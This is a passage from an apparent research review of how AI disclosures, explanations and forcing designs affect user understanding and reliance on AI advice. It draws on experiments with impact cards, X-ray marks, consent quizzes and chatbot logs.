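| Average time | 7 min 40 s / 6 min 5 s | 9 min 55 s / 7 min 24 s | 6 min 34 s / 5 min 26 s |
| Email quality (1 to 5) | 2.17 / 3.53 | 2.31 / 3.59 | 1.91 / 2.92 |
| Arguments per email | 2.61 / 3.53 | 2.95 / 3.26 | 1.57 / 2.34 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 59 / 67 | 58 / 69 | 49 / 63 |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

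All three groups worked faster and wrote better emails with the card than with the report. Members of the public who had the card scored higher than professionals who had the report. Giving some groups the report instead would therefore bring no benefit, at least on this measure. The result supports clear writing more than it supports separate versions for different audiences.

The public liked the card most but improved least, by 1.01 points compared with 1.36 for developers. Bogucka and colleagues did not report a test of whether the card's effect differed between groups, so this gap may be due to chance.

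Two of the researchers scored the emails without knowing which document each writer had used, though they did know the writer's group. They gave the same rating 85% of the time and settled the rest in discussion. They looked for a clear recommendation that was specific to the system and drew on its risks, safeguards, benefits and data. The card has headings for most of these, so a writer who just followed those headings would have earned a good score. The scores do not show whether participants understood the system or made a sensible recommendation. Participants did not use the AI, so the study did not measure reliance on it.

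Some participants in each professional group preferred the report because they found too little detail in the card. The card serves as a first layer, with a QR code that links to the full report, and its designers do not see it as a replacement. But the experiment tested the two documents separately, so it cannot show how many people would have followed the link.

Shortening a disclosure can also change how trustworthy the system seems. Bogucka and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Bracamonte and colleagues showed non-experts short and long versions of an AI model card. Participants found the short version easier to understand, but it made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Both results concern participants' impressions, so they do not show whether the lower trust was better calibrated.

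### The same explanation for experts and novices

Experts tend to discount good advice from an AI and novices tend to follow bad advice, according to earlier research cited in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026). That could justify giving experts persuasive explanations and novices cautious ones. Whether it would work depends on how each group responds to the same material.

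Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, gave the same explanations to 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online work platform. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, after a short training module on the subject. The AI's verdict was right on 16 of every 20 items. Participants saw this verdict alone, with written reasoning, with highlighted words or with both, depending on the condition. The table, calculated from each group's error rates, includes discrimination (*d′*).

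| Shown with the verdict | Tutors: right / wrong verdicts followed | Tutors' *d′* | Others: right / wrong verdicts followed | Others' *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% / 66% | 0.4 | 87% / 76% | 0.4 |
| Written reasoning | 84% / 75% | 0.3 | 89% / 80% | 0.4 |
| Highlighting | 80% / 65% | 0.4 | 90% / 79% | 0.5 |
| Both | 84% / 72% | 0.4 | 92% / 84% | 0.4 |

The tutors followed less of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, but were no better than the other participants at telling the two apart. Written reasoning made both groups more willing to accept right and wrong advice, without making either group more discerning. Participants' answers separated the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones slightly better when they worked without it, with a *d′* of 0.6 for tutors and 0.7 for the others.

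No explanation had a statistically significant effect on overall accuracy, but there is a faint sign that each group gained more from a different explanation, as tailoring requires. Reasoning raised tutors' accuracy by 2.3 points and highlighting raised it by 0.4, while the other group gained 0.6 points from reasoning and 2.0 from highlighting. The researchers did not report a test of whether the effects differed between groups. Even if they did differ, both groups were most accurate with reasoning and highlighting together (72.9% and 76.8%), so a single version would have been enough. That version took both groups about twice as long as the verdict alone, and both would have scored 80% by accepting every verdict.

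The tutors may not have had any useful expertise. Their average age was 22, and without the AI they were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the other participants.

The difference in expertise was much clearer in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), which compared radiologists with doctors in internal and emergency medicine. The 222 physicians reviewed chest X-rays alongside written diagnostic advice, with or without marks on the image showing where the problem was. The marks improved accuracy by 5.66% among the non-radiologists, which was statistically significant, and by 3.41% among the radiologists, which was not.

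Both groups did better with the marks, and the radiologists also seemed to benefit substantially on the hardest X-ray. The improvement was statistically significant only for the non-specialists, but that does not establish that the two groups differ, and the published analysis did not test that difference directly. The sensible design would again be to show the marks to everyone.

A disclosure about the source of the advice did seem to affect radiologists and other physicians differently. For some cases the researchers said that the advice came from an AI, and for others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists were 0.32 points more confident in their diagnosis, on a seven-point scale, when they were told the advice came from an AI. The difference among other physicians was only 0.06 points. All the advice in the experiment was correct, so the results do not show whether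 this extra confidence, or the marks on the images, would have led physicians to accept errors.

Other comparisons rely on people's ratings of their own understanding of charts produced by methods such as SHAP, which estimates how much each factor contributed to a prediction. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), adding tailored text to the charts helped lay people feel they understood them, but made little difference to doctors, who rated every format highly and wanted the text kept short. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that AI-written explanations of such charts raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points out of five and perceived trust by 0.26, with larger gains among people who had less experience with the charts. These are interactions of the kind in case 1, where a text helps one group more without obviously harming the other.

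A person's knowledge can also vary from one question to the next. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants found explanations of the AI's verdict more useful than no explanation only when they knew nothing about the claim. Prior knowledge otherwise had no detectable effect on how they judged explanations or how often they agreed with the AI. The exam-problem trial by Palod and colleagues likewise suggested that a reasoning summary may suit people who cannot solve a problem better than people who think they might. The same person could be in both positions within minutes, so choosing a version by job title would not account for the difference.

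### Labels for clinicians and other professionals

The best reason for separate versions may be that groups need different facts, whatever their reading level. A doctor needs to know which patients a model suits, while a patient may only need to know that a doctor will check the result. The three groups in the impact card study had much the same task, so the study could hardly have detected a need for different content.

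Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, proposed "Model Facts", a one-page label for clinicians on when and how to use a model's output, and when and how not to. The label could guide clinicians' reliance on a model more directly than a general model card could, because it addresses the decision they are making. But the paper is a design proposal, so it isn't evidence that clinicians who read the label catch more errors.

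There is some reason to expect that writing disclosures for different audiences has only a modest effect. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* concludes that successful use of healthcare AI tools depends less on how developers present explanations than on the model's clinical performance and professionals' initial attitudes. The study used simulated patients, and some participants may have rushed the questionnaire.

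Professionals also say they want tailored documents. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed a label modelled on the European energy label for appliances to 16 people who work with or study AI. The interviewees liked its simplicity, though some misunderstood parts of it, and the researchers recommend labels that readers can customise. These interviews record what people prefer, and all the participants had some understanding of AI.

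Descriptions written for the public can keep most of their substance. In *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions*, Saxon, Levy and colleagues (2021) used language models to score 55 descriptions of AI systems on how much a reader could reconstruct about the system and how well the style suited a general reader. One measure of completeness correlated at −0.33 with plain style, which accounts for about 11% of the variation. Another correlated at 0.20, which could easily be due to chance. Completeness and plain style therefore conflict only mildly, if at all, and many writers could probably achieve both.

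### Simulated readers

The clearest evidence that each group needs its own version comes from AI models acting as readers. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns one medical prediction into three explanations, for patients, clinicians and data scientists. Three AI judges ranked these against explanations from other systems. The patient version came first when the judges ranked texts for patients but scored far below average when they ranked texts for data scientists, a reversal like the one in case 2.

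The AI judges also matched every explanation to its intended audience. People may find this harder. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) tested a different system, and its participants identified the intended reader 49.8% of the time in a construction example. In an agricultural example, they recognised 90% of the explanations for AI experts but only 23.3% of those for non-experts. AI judges and AI writers may associate the same style with texts for patients, whether or not that style helps patients.

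Musicco and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, five from each audience, but each person rated only the version written for their own group, so the ratings cannot show whether patients would have done worse with the clinicians' text. Clinicians gave an average of 4.1 out of 5 when asked whether the explanation had increased their trust in the AI, while patients gave 3.0. The two prediction models were right 68% and 77% of the time, so the patients' lower rating does not necessarily mean that their version failed.

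A study of game players shows how far simulated readers can differ from real ones. In *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) studied how players of the strategy game StarCraft II respond when they learn that their AI opponent has superhuman abilities. Most of the "users" were personas that Google's Gemini model played from written profiles. The researchers also ran a study with 32 real people. The table gives average ratings out of five, without and then with disclosure.

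| Rating | Simulated players | Real players |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, novices | 2.45 / 4.50 | 3.50 / 4.80 |
| Trust, experts | 1.70 / 4.35 | 3.25 / 4.60 |
| Fairness, novices | 1.85 / 3.65 | 3.50 / 2.20 |
| Fairness, experts | 1.55 / 3.45 | 3.75 / 3.00 |

Disclosure raised trust among both simulated and real players at these skill levels. But the simulated players thought disclosure made the AI fairer, while the real players thought it made the AI less fair. Real players of intermediate skill, though, trusted the AI less after disclosure (3.00 compared with 3.75), whereas the simulated novice group, which included intermediates, trusted it much more. The 32 real players were spread over three skill levels and three conditions, so each of their average ratings comes from only a few people and is uncertain too.

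The personas also took part in an experiment with a chatbot assistant. A statement about the assistant's advanced abilities raised novices' trust from 3.5 to 4.45 and lowered experts' trust from 2.05 to 1.35. Some of the difference between novices and experts was built in, because the profiles told Gemini how each character thinks and changes its mind, and the researchers discarded and repeated runs in which a persona acted out of character. The same result in real people would be a strong argument for separate versions.

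Chua and colleagues rightly call the persona results "hypothesis-generating". Simulations like these can help researchers find confusing questions or choose which disclosures to test on people. The results are a language model's predictions of how novices and experts would respond, and they may be exaggerated. Every expert persona gave the undisclosed AI the maximum rating for toxicity, which would be unusual among people. The paper also describes the same change in experts' trust as an increase in one place and a decrease in another.

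### The costs of separate versions

Versions for different audiences can contradict each other even when they have the same source. The three explanations by Musicco and colleagues came from a fixed record of each prediction, but the system was designed to rank factors patients can change, such as body mass index, higher in the patient version and factors they cannot change, such as age, lower. This may be good health advice, but it could mislead patients about what drove the prediction.

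The patient version also left out all the numerical values. An AI checker could confirm whether a factor had raised or lowered the predicted risk about 70% of the time in the patient version, and almost always in the other two. Vaguer wording may explain part of this gap, but some drafts were wrong. In one stroke case, the system's internal reviewer caught a patient text that listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, when both had lowered the predicted risk. The patient version was not especially easy to read either. It averaged a 12th-grade reading level, twice that of the 14-page consent form that did best in the stroke trial.

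*Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?* (2025) found that AI-written explanations for specialists were less accurate than those for the general public. A developer who uses AI to write several versions of a disclosure would need to check each one.

The amount of checking depends on how the developer organises the versions. Six separately written versions make 15 pairs that could disagree, and a correction to one may require changes to the other five. If the developer instead checks each version against one full record, it needs only six comparisons.

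The more serious problem is that the public may not learn what experts know. Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024), in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, propose a separate model card for policymakers, with plainer descriptions that would be insufficient for researchers. They also warn that leaving safety details out of a card can hurt a policy audience more than the technical readers for whom developers usually write. In their example, a model's training data included a public dataset with a known safety problem, but the model card gave too little information about the data's origin for policymakers to ask about the problem.

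Sorting readers creates a similar risk. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* classifies people as experts by how expert they feel, and a website that asked visitors to choose between a simple and a technical version would also rely largely on self-assessment. Overconfident readers might choose a version they can't follow, and cautious readers might miss a warning they would have understood.

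Developers can avoid some of these problems by making every version public and linking each to the full record. Gilbert, Adler and colleagues argue that medical AI labels for patients, health care providers and deploying organisations need user testing and links to deeper layers of open information. A patient whose explanation began with body mass index could then open the clinicians' version and find that age had counted for more. Judging by the privacy experiments, few patients would do this, but a relative, a doctor or a journalist could do it for them.

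## Experiments that make the reader respond

Readers can ignore a disclosure written for them as easily as they ignore a general warning. Some designs try to prevent this by requiring an action, such as passing a quiz, repeating the main points aloud, or answering a question before seeing the AI's answer. The trials of quizzes and of repeating the main points come from privacy and medicine, so they are evidence about AI only by analogy. Experiments that made people decide first, or wait, directly tested reliance on AI advice but did not test tiered disclosures.

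### A quiz before consent

In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues asked 293 parents of children aged 3 to 8 to decide whether their child could use a learning website called KidsZone. Each parent received the full privacy policy, more than a thousand words long, in one of six versions, then answered six multiple-choice questions from memory. The pass mark was 80%, so parents needed five right answers.

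In three of the versions, parents who failed had to review the policy and take the quiz again, and they could consent only if they passed. In the "timed" versions, parents had to spend at least five seconds on each slide or page.

| Version | Passed first time | Average first score | Median time on policy | Found the process a burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17.4% | 52% | 10 seconds | 17.4% |
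| Key terms highlighted | 19.1% | 54% | 8 seconds | 19.1% |
| Highlighting and short explanations, with retake | 20.8% | 54% | 39 seconds | 40.8% |
| Plain text, then timed slides, with retake | 41.7% | 60% | 70 seconds | 31.2% |
| Highlighting on six timed pages | 30.6% | 63% | 55 seconds | 24.5% |
| Highlighting and explanations on six timed pages, with retake | 14.5% | 52% | 51 seconds | 43.6% |

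The slides had the highest pass rate, but the evidence that they beat plain text is weak. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, the only reliable difference in pass rates was between the slides and the version in the last row. Average scores did not differ significantly between the six versions.

Each version also combined several changes. The slides enforced a delay, repeated the key terms and presented them as questions and answers, which may have been good practice for a quiz. The delay alone does not seem to have been enough, because parents who saw the last version also had to wait on each page, and fewer of them passed than parents who read plain text.

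Ma and colleagues report that 64.9% of people who retook the quiz improved their score. This is the average of the three groups' rates. The group figures imply that 75 of 113 people (66%) improved. Only 29 of the 113 passed.

Some of the improvement probably came from remembering the questions. Before the retake, parents learned which of their answers were wrong, but not what the right ones were. Most questions had four options, so a parent who ruled out the first choice and guessed again had a one in three chance of being right. Parents corrected just under half of their wrong answers. Those with the untimed explanations spent a median of only 8.5 seconds on the policy before the retake, yet their average score rose by 14 percentage points. New questions about the same terms would have been a better test of learning.

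In the three versions without a retake, parents could consent regardless of their score, and 107 of the 110 who failed (97.3%) consented, as did 31 of the 32 who passed. Knowing the terms made no visible difference to the decision, perhaps because this policy contained little to alarm a parent, or because no real child's data was at stake. A click on "I agree" is therefore poor evidence of comprehension, but the experiment does not show that the parents who failed would have refused if they had understood more.

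Parents' own ratings were no better as evidence. Those given the plain text agreed 81.5% of the time with statements that they had fully read the policy and understood its terms, although half spent ten seconds or less on it.

### Corrections and repeating back in medicine

In medicine, staff can go through a patient's mistakes with them. In *The Knowledge Test Feedback Intervention (KTFI) increases knowledge level*, Kesänen, Leino-Kilpi and colleagues gave a 27-question test to 100 Finnish patients awaiting surgery for a narrowing of the spinal canal. Half then received a corrected copy of their test and a phone call, averaging 21 minutes, in which a nurse discussed their right and wrong answers. The other patients had a call about their medical history, so both groups got some extra attention.

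Patients who received corrections improved from an average of 13.4 right answers to 21.6 when they entered hospital, and still averaged 20.3 six months after the operation. The other group's average never rose above 15.4. When patients left hospital, the gap between the two groups' averages was six questions, or about 1.6 standard deviations.

The effect is large and lasting, but the researchers measured it with the same test they had corrected and sent to patients, so some patients may have learned the answers without understanding much else about the operation. The call resembled a layered disclosure, because patients could choose whether to discuss each topic in general terms or in detail. Unlike someone writing a notice, the nurse knew what each patient had misunderstood.

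Asking patients to explain the operation in their own words had a much smaller effect in *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010). This trial randomly assigned 575 patients at seven US veterans' hospitals to an ordinary consent discussion or one in which they repeated back what they had heard. Comprehension averaged 71.4% with repeating back and 68.2% without. The largest gain, 5.7 percentage points, was among patients having surgery on an artery in the neck.

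Discussions with repeating back lasted 2.6 minutes longer, and the extra time may have helped as much as the technique. Aaron Fink, a surgeon who studied consent in the same hospital system, made a similar point in ScienceBlog's *Study finds patients benefit from thorough discussion of recommended operations*, which reports that longer discussions and repeating back had the strongest influence on comprehension. There is little other evidence to separate the effect of the time from that of the technique. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* lists only a handful of trials as the available literature for surgery.

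In medical research, Nishimura and colleagues found three randomised tests of quizzes with feedback, only one of which significantly improved understanding. In that trial, elderly volunteers who made any mistakes repeated the quiz up to three times. The quiz group scored 89%, compared with 69% for the control group, but had no significant advantage on a later memory test. In the other two comparisons, average scores were 10 or 11 points higher with feedback, but the samples had only 24 and 32 participants and neither difference was statistically significant.

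Nishimura and colleagues also warn that many trials retest only the people who failed the first time, a weakness the KidsZone retakes share. People who were unlucky on one test tend to do better on the next, even if they learned nothing in between.

In *Corrected feedback*, Festinger, Dugosh and colleagues (2010) avoided this problem by testing everyone repeatedly. Their 135 participants, offenders with drug problems who had joined a study, took a quiz about it two weeks after consenting and again after one, two and three months. Only one group had its errors corrected, and that group remembered significantly more. Since both groups took the same number of quizzes, practice alone cannot explain the difference, though corrections help most when the same questions come up again.

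AI explanations rarely allow this kind of exchange. Afroogh and colleagues cite an analysis of 34 explainable AI systems in which interactive explanations contributed most to users' understanding but were used least.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing functions* are designed to make people think before they accept an answer. They began in fields such as medicine and aviation, with checklists and compulsory pauses before a diagnosis, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026).

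Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both, but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they gave their own answer first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it. The analysis covered 199 people, most of whom tried two designs.

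The table gives the results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove. The row for right advice is calculated from the other averages.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right | – | about 72% | about 67% |

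Forcing designs reduced overreliance on the AI for this choice, but people using them still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. For the whole decision, including the replacement, people followed wrong advice 26% of the time with the forcing designs and 30% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting.

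Overall accuracy hardly changed because people with the forcing designs seem to have followed less of the AI's right advice too. Judging by the averages, they lost about five percentage points when the AI was right, a rise in underreliance. On these figures, discrimination (*d′*) was about 0.5 with the forcing designs and 0.2 without them. This suggests that the designs modestly improved discrimination as well as making people more cautious, but the researchers did not test the change in underreliance directly.

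Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is its accuracy, the change in the user's accuracy at these rates is:

Change = 19 × (1 − *a*) − 5 × *a* percentage points

The gain and the loss cancel out when the AI is right about 79% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the forcing designs would make users nearly four points less accurate. People might respond differently to a better AI, and a rare error could matter more than several unnecessary rejections. Still, a design that helped users of the unreliable AI of 2021 could harm users of a much better one.

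Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding mental work. The paper also describes an experiment that gave some people only part of the AI's solution, so that they had to do some of the work. These people relied on wrong answers less than those who got no explanation, but people who got the complete solution relied on them even less.

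*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. This suggests making answers easier to check as an alternative to forcing, which makes them harder to accept.

Ghosh and colleagues had a more encouraging result when they asked people to question the AI before reviewing its work. Their 214 participants did writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews, with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and a third had to do both. A control group did neither.

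Looking for assumptions in the AI's plan reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort, but users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Doing both exercises may have been no help, or even harmful. Both involved criticising the plan, so the results provide little evidence about deciding before seeing advice.

Committing to an answer could also make people too attached to it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites evidence that people often discount advice that is far from their first judgement, and that people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. But it also cites a study in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they had strongly disagreed at first. The data that Berger and colleagues pooled showed underreliance, but included no comparison with people who saw the advice immediately, so they can't show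 whether committing first caused it.

### What the extra effort costs

The time needed can be small for a single decision. In the KidsZone experiment, participants took a median of 152 seconds to read the policy and complete the first quiz with the slides, and 122 seconds with plain text. But if a chatbot took an extra 30 seconds before every answer, someone who asks it 20 questions a day would wait an extra ten minutes a day.

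More KidsZone parents complained of a burden when they had to retake the quiz. In the meal experiment, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5), but did not rate them as significantly harder to use or less appealing. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

A compulsory quiz can also exclude people. In the three KidsZone versions that required a pass, 84 of 151 parents (56%) never passed, even with a second attempt. On the first attempt, 11.8% of parents with a high school education or less passed, compared with 32.1% of those with a graduate degree. Less educated parents did better than graduates on the retake, but these groups were small. A company that required users to pass such a quiz would turn away many people who could have used the system safely, disproportionately those with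 less education. An easier quiz would admit more people but provide weaker evidence that they understood.

A similar concern with forcing designs is that the people most likely to accept an answer without thinking may gain least from a prompt to think. Buçinca and colleagues found that these designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than others, which fits the later result from psychiatry.

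It is unclear how quickly any benefit would wear off. Participants in the meal experiment answered only 12 scored questions with each design. After months of use, people might type a meaningless first answer to reach the advice, or look at another screen during the pause. The parents who spent a few seconds on the policy before retaking the quiz were already doing the minimum. The studies that followed patients and offenders for months show that people can remember corrected facts, but not that they continue to think carefully about every new answer.

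A quiz probably works best for a fact that stays true across many answers and that users often get wrong. For example, when the marketplace seller first asked about fees, the chatbot could have quizzed the seller on whether it could check the Help Center that day, and corrected a wrong answer immediately. This would take a few seconds and would not need to lock anyone out.

Making people decide before they see the AI's answer suits cases where they have relevant knowledge, the AI is often wrong and a mistake would be serious, such as a doctor reading a difficult scan. It still needs testing in those cases, since a similar requirement did not help the physicians who were looking for malfunctions in a diagnostic AI. It makes little sense for someone looking up a fee, who has no opinion to commit to. When an AI agent is about to start a long task or spend money, it may be worth interrupting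 the user with a question about the assumptions in its plan, but only before steps that would be hard to undo.

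## What people do with disclosures in everyday use

Almost everyone in the experiments knew that a researcher wanted them to read something, answer questions or make a decision. In ordinary life, people come across terms, warnings and AI answers while trying to do something else, and nobody pays them to read. Records of how people behave in these situations don't include comprehension scores, and the records for AI are patchy, but they help to show whether the laboratory results hold in everyday use.

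### Opening the terms, and saying so

In surveys that the Behavioural Insights Team reviewed for the UK government, the share of internet users who said they read privacy policies or terms and conditions ranged from 1% to 65%. The rates in logged behaviour are near the bottom of that range or below it. In one project, more than 90,000 American households let a research company's software record the address of every page they visited. The 2007 data covered 131,729 visits to software retailers' websites, and the households opened a licence agreement in 63 of them, about one visit in 2,000.

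Some of the gap arises because surveys can count people, while logs count visits. Suppose 100 people each visit 50 online shops a year, and 30 of them open the terms once. A survey of who has read any terms that year will correctly give 30%, while a log of visits will correctly give 30 out of 5,000, or 0.6%.

People also overstate how much of a disclosure they read, either because they feel they should have read it or because they count a glance as reading. Many of the KidsZone parents said they had fully read a policy after spending about ten seconds on it. In another experiment, with 9,953 people, 9.4% opened the terms of a mock website when this was optional. When the page made people scroll through the terms, 77.9% said they had at least scanned them. The first figure counts clicks and the second is self-reported, so the difference does not show how much more people read when they had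 to scroll.

The wording of the question also affects the results. Fewer than 11% of a small sample of computer security professionals said they *always* read the privacy policies of websites they visit. Many more might have said they *sometimes* do.

The Behavioural Insights Team looked for field records of how often people open privacy policies and found none. The closest figures come from studies. For example, 2.5% of people opened the fitness app's notice, and none of 429 people chose the option to learn more in an online consent notice. Clicks are also imperfect evidence, since people can open a document without reading it.

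A survey that asked users whether they check a chatbot's answers would have the same problems. Someone who checked one answer last month could truthfully say yes. Chat logs avoid this by recording what users wrote after each answer.

### Questions and objections in real chats

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's reply, from two collections of English conversations. ShareChat contains chats that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to have them recorded, up to July 2025.

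An AI model sorted the replies. It set aside those that did not respond to a checkable claim or recommendation, and put each of the remaining 368,644 into one of three groups:

- *checking*, where the user asks for evidence, reasons or confirmation without offering another answer, as in "What is your source?";
- *challenging*, where the user says the answer is wrong or proposes a different one; and
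- *accepting*, where the user carries on without visibly doing either.

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). Typing "are you sure?" takes much less effort than opening a document, which may be why it is so much more common.

The true rate of checking and challenging could be higher or lower. A human reviewer agreed with about 90% of the model's checking and challenging labels, but only 81% of its accepting labels. If many of the wrongly labelled acceptances were checks or challenges, the rate would be several points higher. The data also leave out every answer that got no reply. Many conversations end with such an answer, and counting the people who simply used it and left would lower the rate.

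Checking in this sense can also fail to help. The marketplace seller who asked whether the fees were current would count as checking, but got only a false assurance.

Biswas and Lin then compared how people replied to answers with and without particular features, after adjusting for factors such as topic, model and answer length. In this table, a ratio of 1.23 means checks were 23% more frequent, relative to acceptances, when the answer had the feature.

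| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Mentions research, reports or experts | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggests that the user verify it | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| States limits or conditions | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Contains a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Declines the request, at least in part | 1.83 | 2.09 |

The figures for web addresses use a coarser adjustment, for the platform instead of the exact model, because so few answers contained one.

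These associations do not show that the wording caused the replies. A chatbot may add caveats to answers that users would have doubted anyway, and a user who objects to a refusal may just want the chatbot to comply. The result for suggestions to verify fits the experiment in which a reminder beside each answer led people to follow wrong advice less often. But the features of an answer predicted the reply poorly, together scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The opening topic, the user's purpose and the position in the conversation predicted it slightly better, at 0.59.

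Few answers gave users a link to open. The chatbots appeared to mention research, experts or another authority in 31.9% of answers, but included a web address in only 1.33%. The real gap is probably smaller, because the software that detected these mentions was right only about two thirds of the time, and the saved chats may omit sources that users saw on screen. Correcting only for the software's errors, Biswas and Lin estimate that mentions outnumbered addresses by between 10 and 20 to one. When an answer really has no link, users have no lower layer to open, so their reluctance to open one doesn't matter.

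Some conversations contained far more questioning than others. In the top tenth of those with at least five relevant replies, over 70% of those replies contained checks or challenges. This group included 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those seeking information and 5.2% of those about writing. The technical help figure may be highest because people who try a suggested fix for a computer problem often find out within a minute whether it works. This explanation fits the experimental evidence that people benefit from having something to test an answer against.

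In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), another collection of recorded conversations, about three quarters of users' messages after the opening request extended or built on the task, and only about 4% retried or revised it. The researchers suggest that users rarely need to rephrase or retry, but the pattern would look the same if users were building on mistakes they had not noticed.

Chat logs cannot show what users privately believed, or whether they checked an answer in another window, asked a colleague or tested it later. A user labelled as accepting an answer may have checked it in any of these ways.

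Biswas and Lin also did not know which answers were right, so we cannot calculate a false trust rate or measure discrimination from their data. In the logs, a user who questions answers at random could look the same as one who picks out the incorrect ones.

### Whether anyone opens the reasoning

Many chatbots let users open a version of the model's reasoning. Developers could count how often people do this, but none appears to have published a figure. Biswas and Lin could tell whether a saved answer came with reasoning text, but not whether the user had looked at it. In ShareChat, users checked and challenged answers with reasoning text more often than answers without it (ratios of 1.32 and 1.50). In WildChat, they checked them about as often (0.99) and challenged them slightly less often (0.86). The two collections differ in their users, models and saved formats, so it is hard to say what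 caused the contrast.

Small user studies give some idea of how people read a model's reasoning. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) tested Hippo, a program that displays the reasoning as a tree users can edit. One participant reported skimming the reasoning in the ordinary layout used for comparison. Some participants saw no need to look at the steps, while another had always wanted to edit them.

Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that reasoning traces were too long, repetitive and badly organised. Some concentrated on the model's initial plan, others on its key assumptions or results, and others on repetition as a sign that it was struggling. A single summary might therefore leave out the part that a particular reader would have examined. Some participants also searched the web to check steps, which is a sensible way to find errors. Ordinary users probably look less closely,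 since few everyday questions are worth the time and these participants had agreed to take part in a study of reasoning.

### What model cards contain

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published figures on how many people open their system cards or how far they read. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) assert that users, parents, clinicians and policymakers are unlikely to consult leaderboards or technical papers when deciding whether to adopt a system. This is plausible, but they give no readership data. Their solution is also a tiered disclosure. An "AI nutrition label" on a public website summarises how a model affects people, and readers can trace the scores back to the underlying tests and conversations. The website's operators could learn a lot about how people use tiered disclosures by counting how many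 visitors go beyond the label.

Researchers have better evidence on what model cards leave out. *ES-Trace* (2026) examined the documentation of AI models that write code, including 26 model cards. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, provides a standard field for carbon emissions, but none of the cards used it. Technical papers scored an average of 1.88 for disclosing emissions and pollution, compared with 0.19 for the cards. Existing standards for model cards and dataset cards cover 14 of the study's 20 topics, but technical papers had the strongest disclosure on ten of them.

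*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that models on Hugging Face almost always had the basic identifying fields, and that the largest gaps were in the model-card fields. The model cards studied in *AdaQE-CG* (2026) contained almost nothing on safety, ethics or performance. Language models accounted for 88% of these cards and had the least complete ones.

A card can work as an upper layer only if its author moves the important facts up from the longer documents. Authors can easily fail to do this, as with the emissions figures, even when a standard provides a place for them. A user who opened one of these cards could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the developer had disclosed nothing about emissions.

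These counts are weak evidence about the long system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. Many models on Hugging Face come from small teams or individuals, who may have nobody to write documentation. Readers of a frontier developer's card are more likely to have trouble finding the relevant passage among hundreds of others.

### Required information about clinical software

The US government recently cited low readership as a reason to stop requiring a disclosure. From January 2025, certified health-record software that included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users access to 31 types of information about the tool. These included who built and paid for it, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and its known risks. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this rule the first federal transparency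 requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

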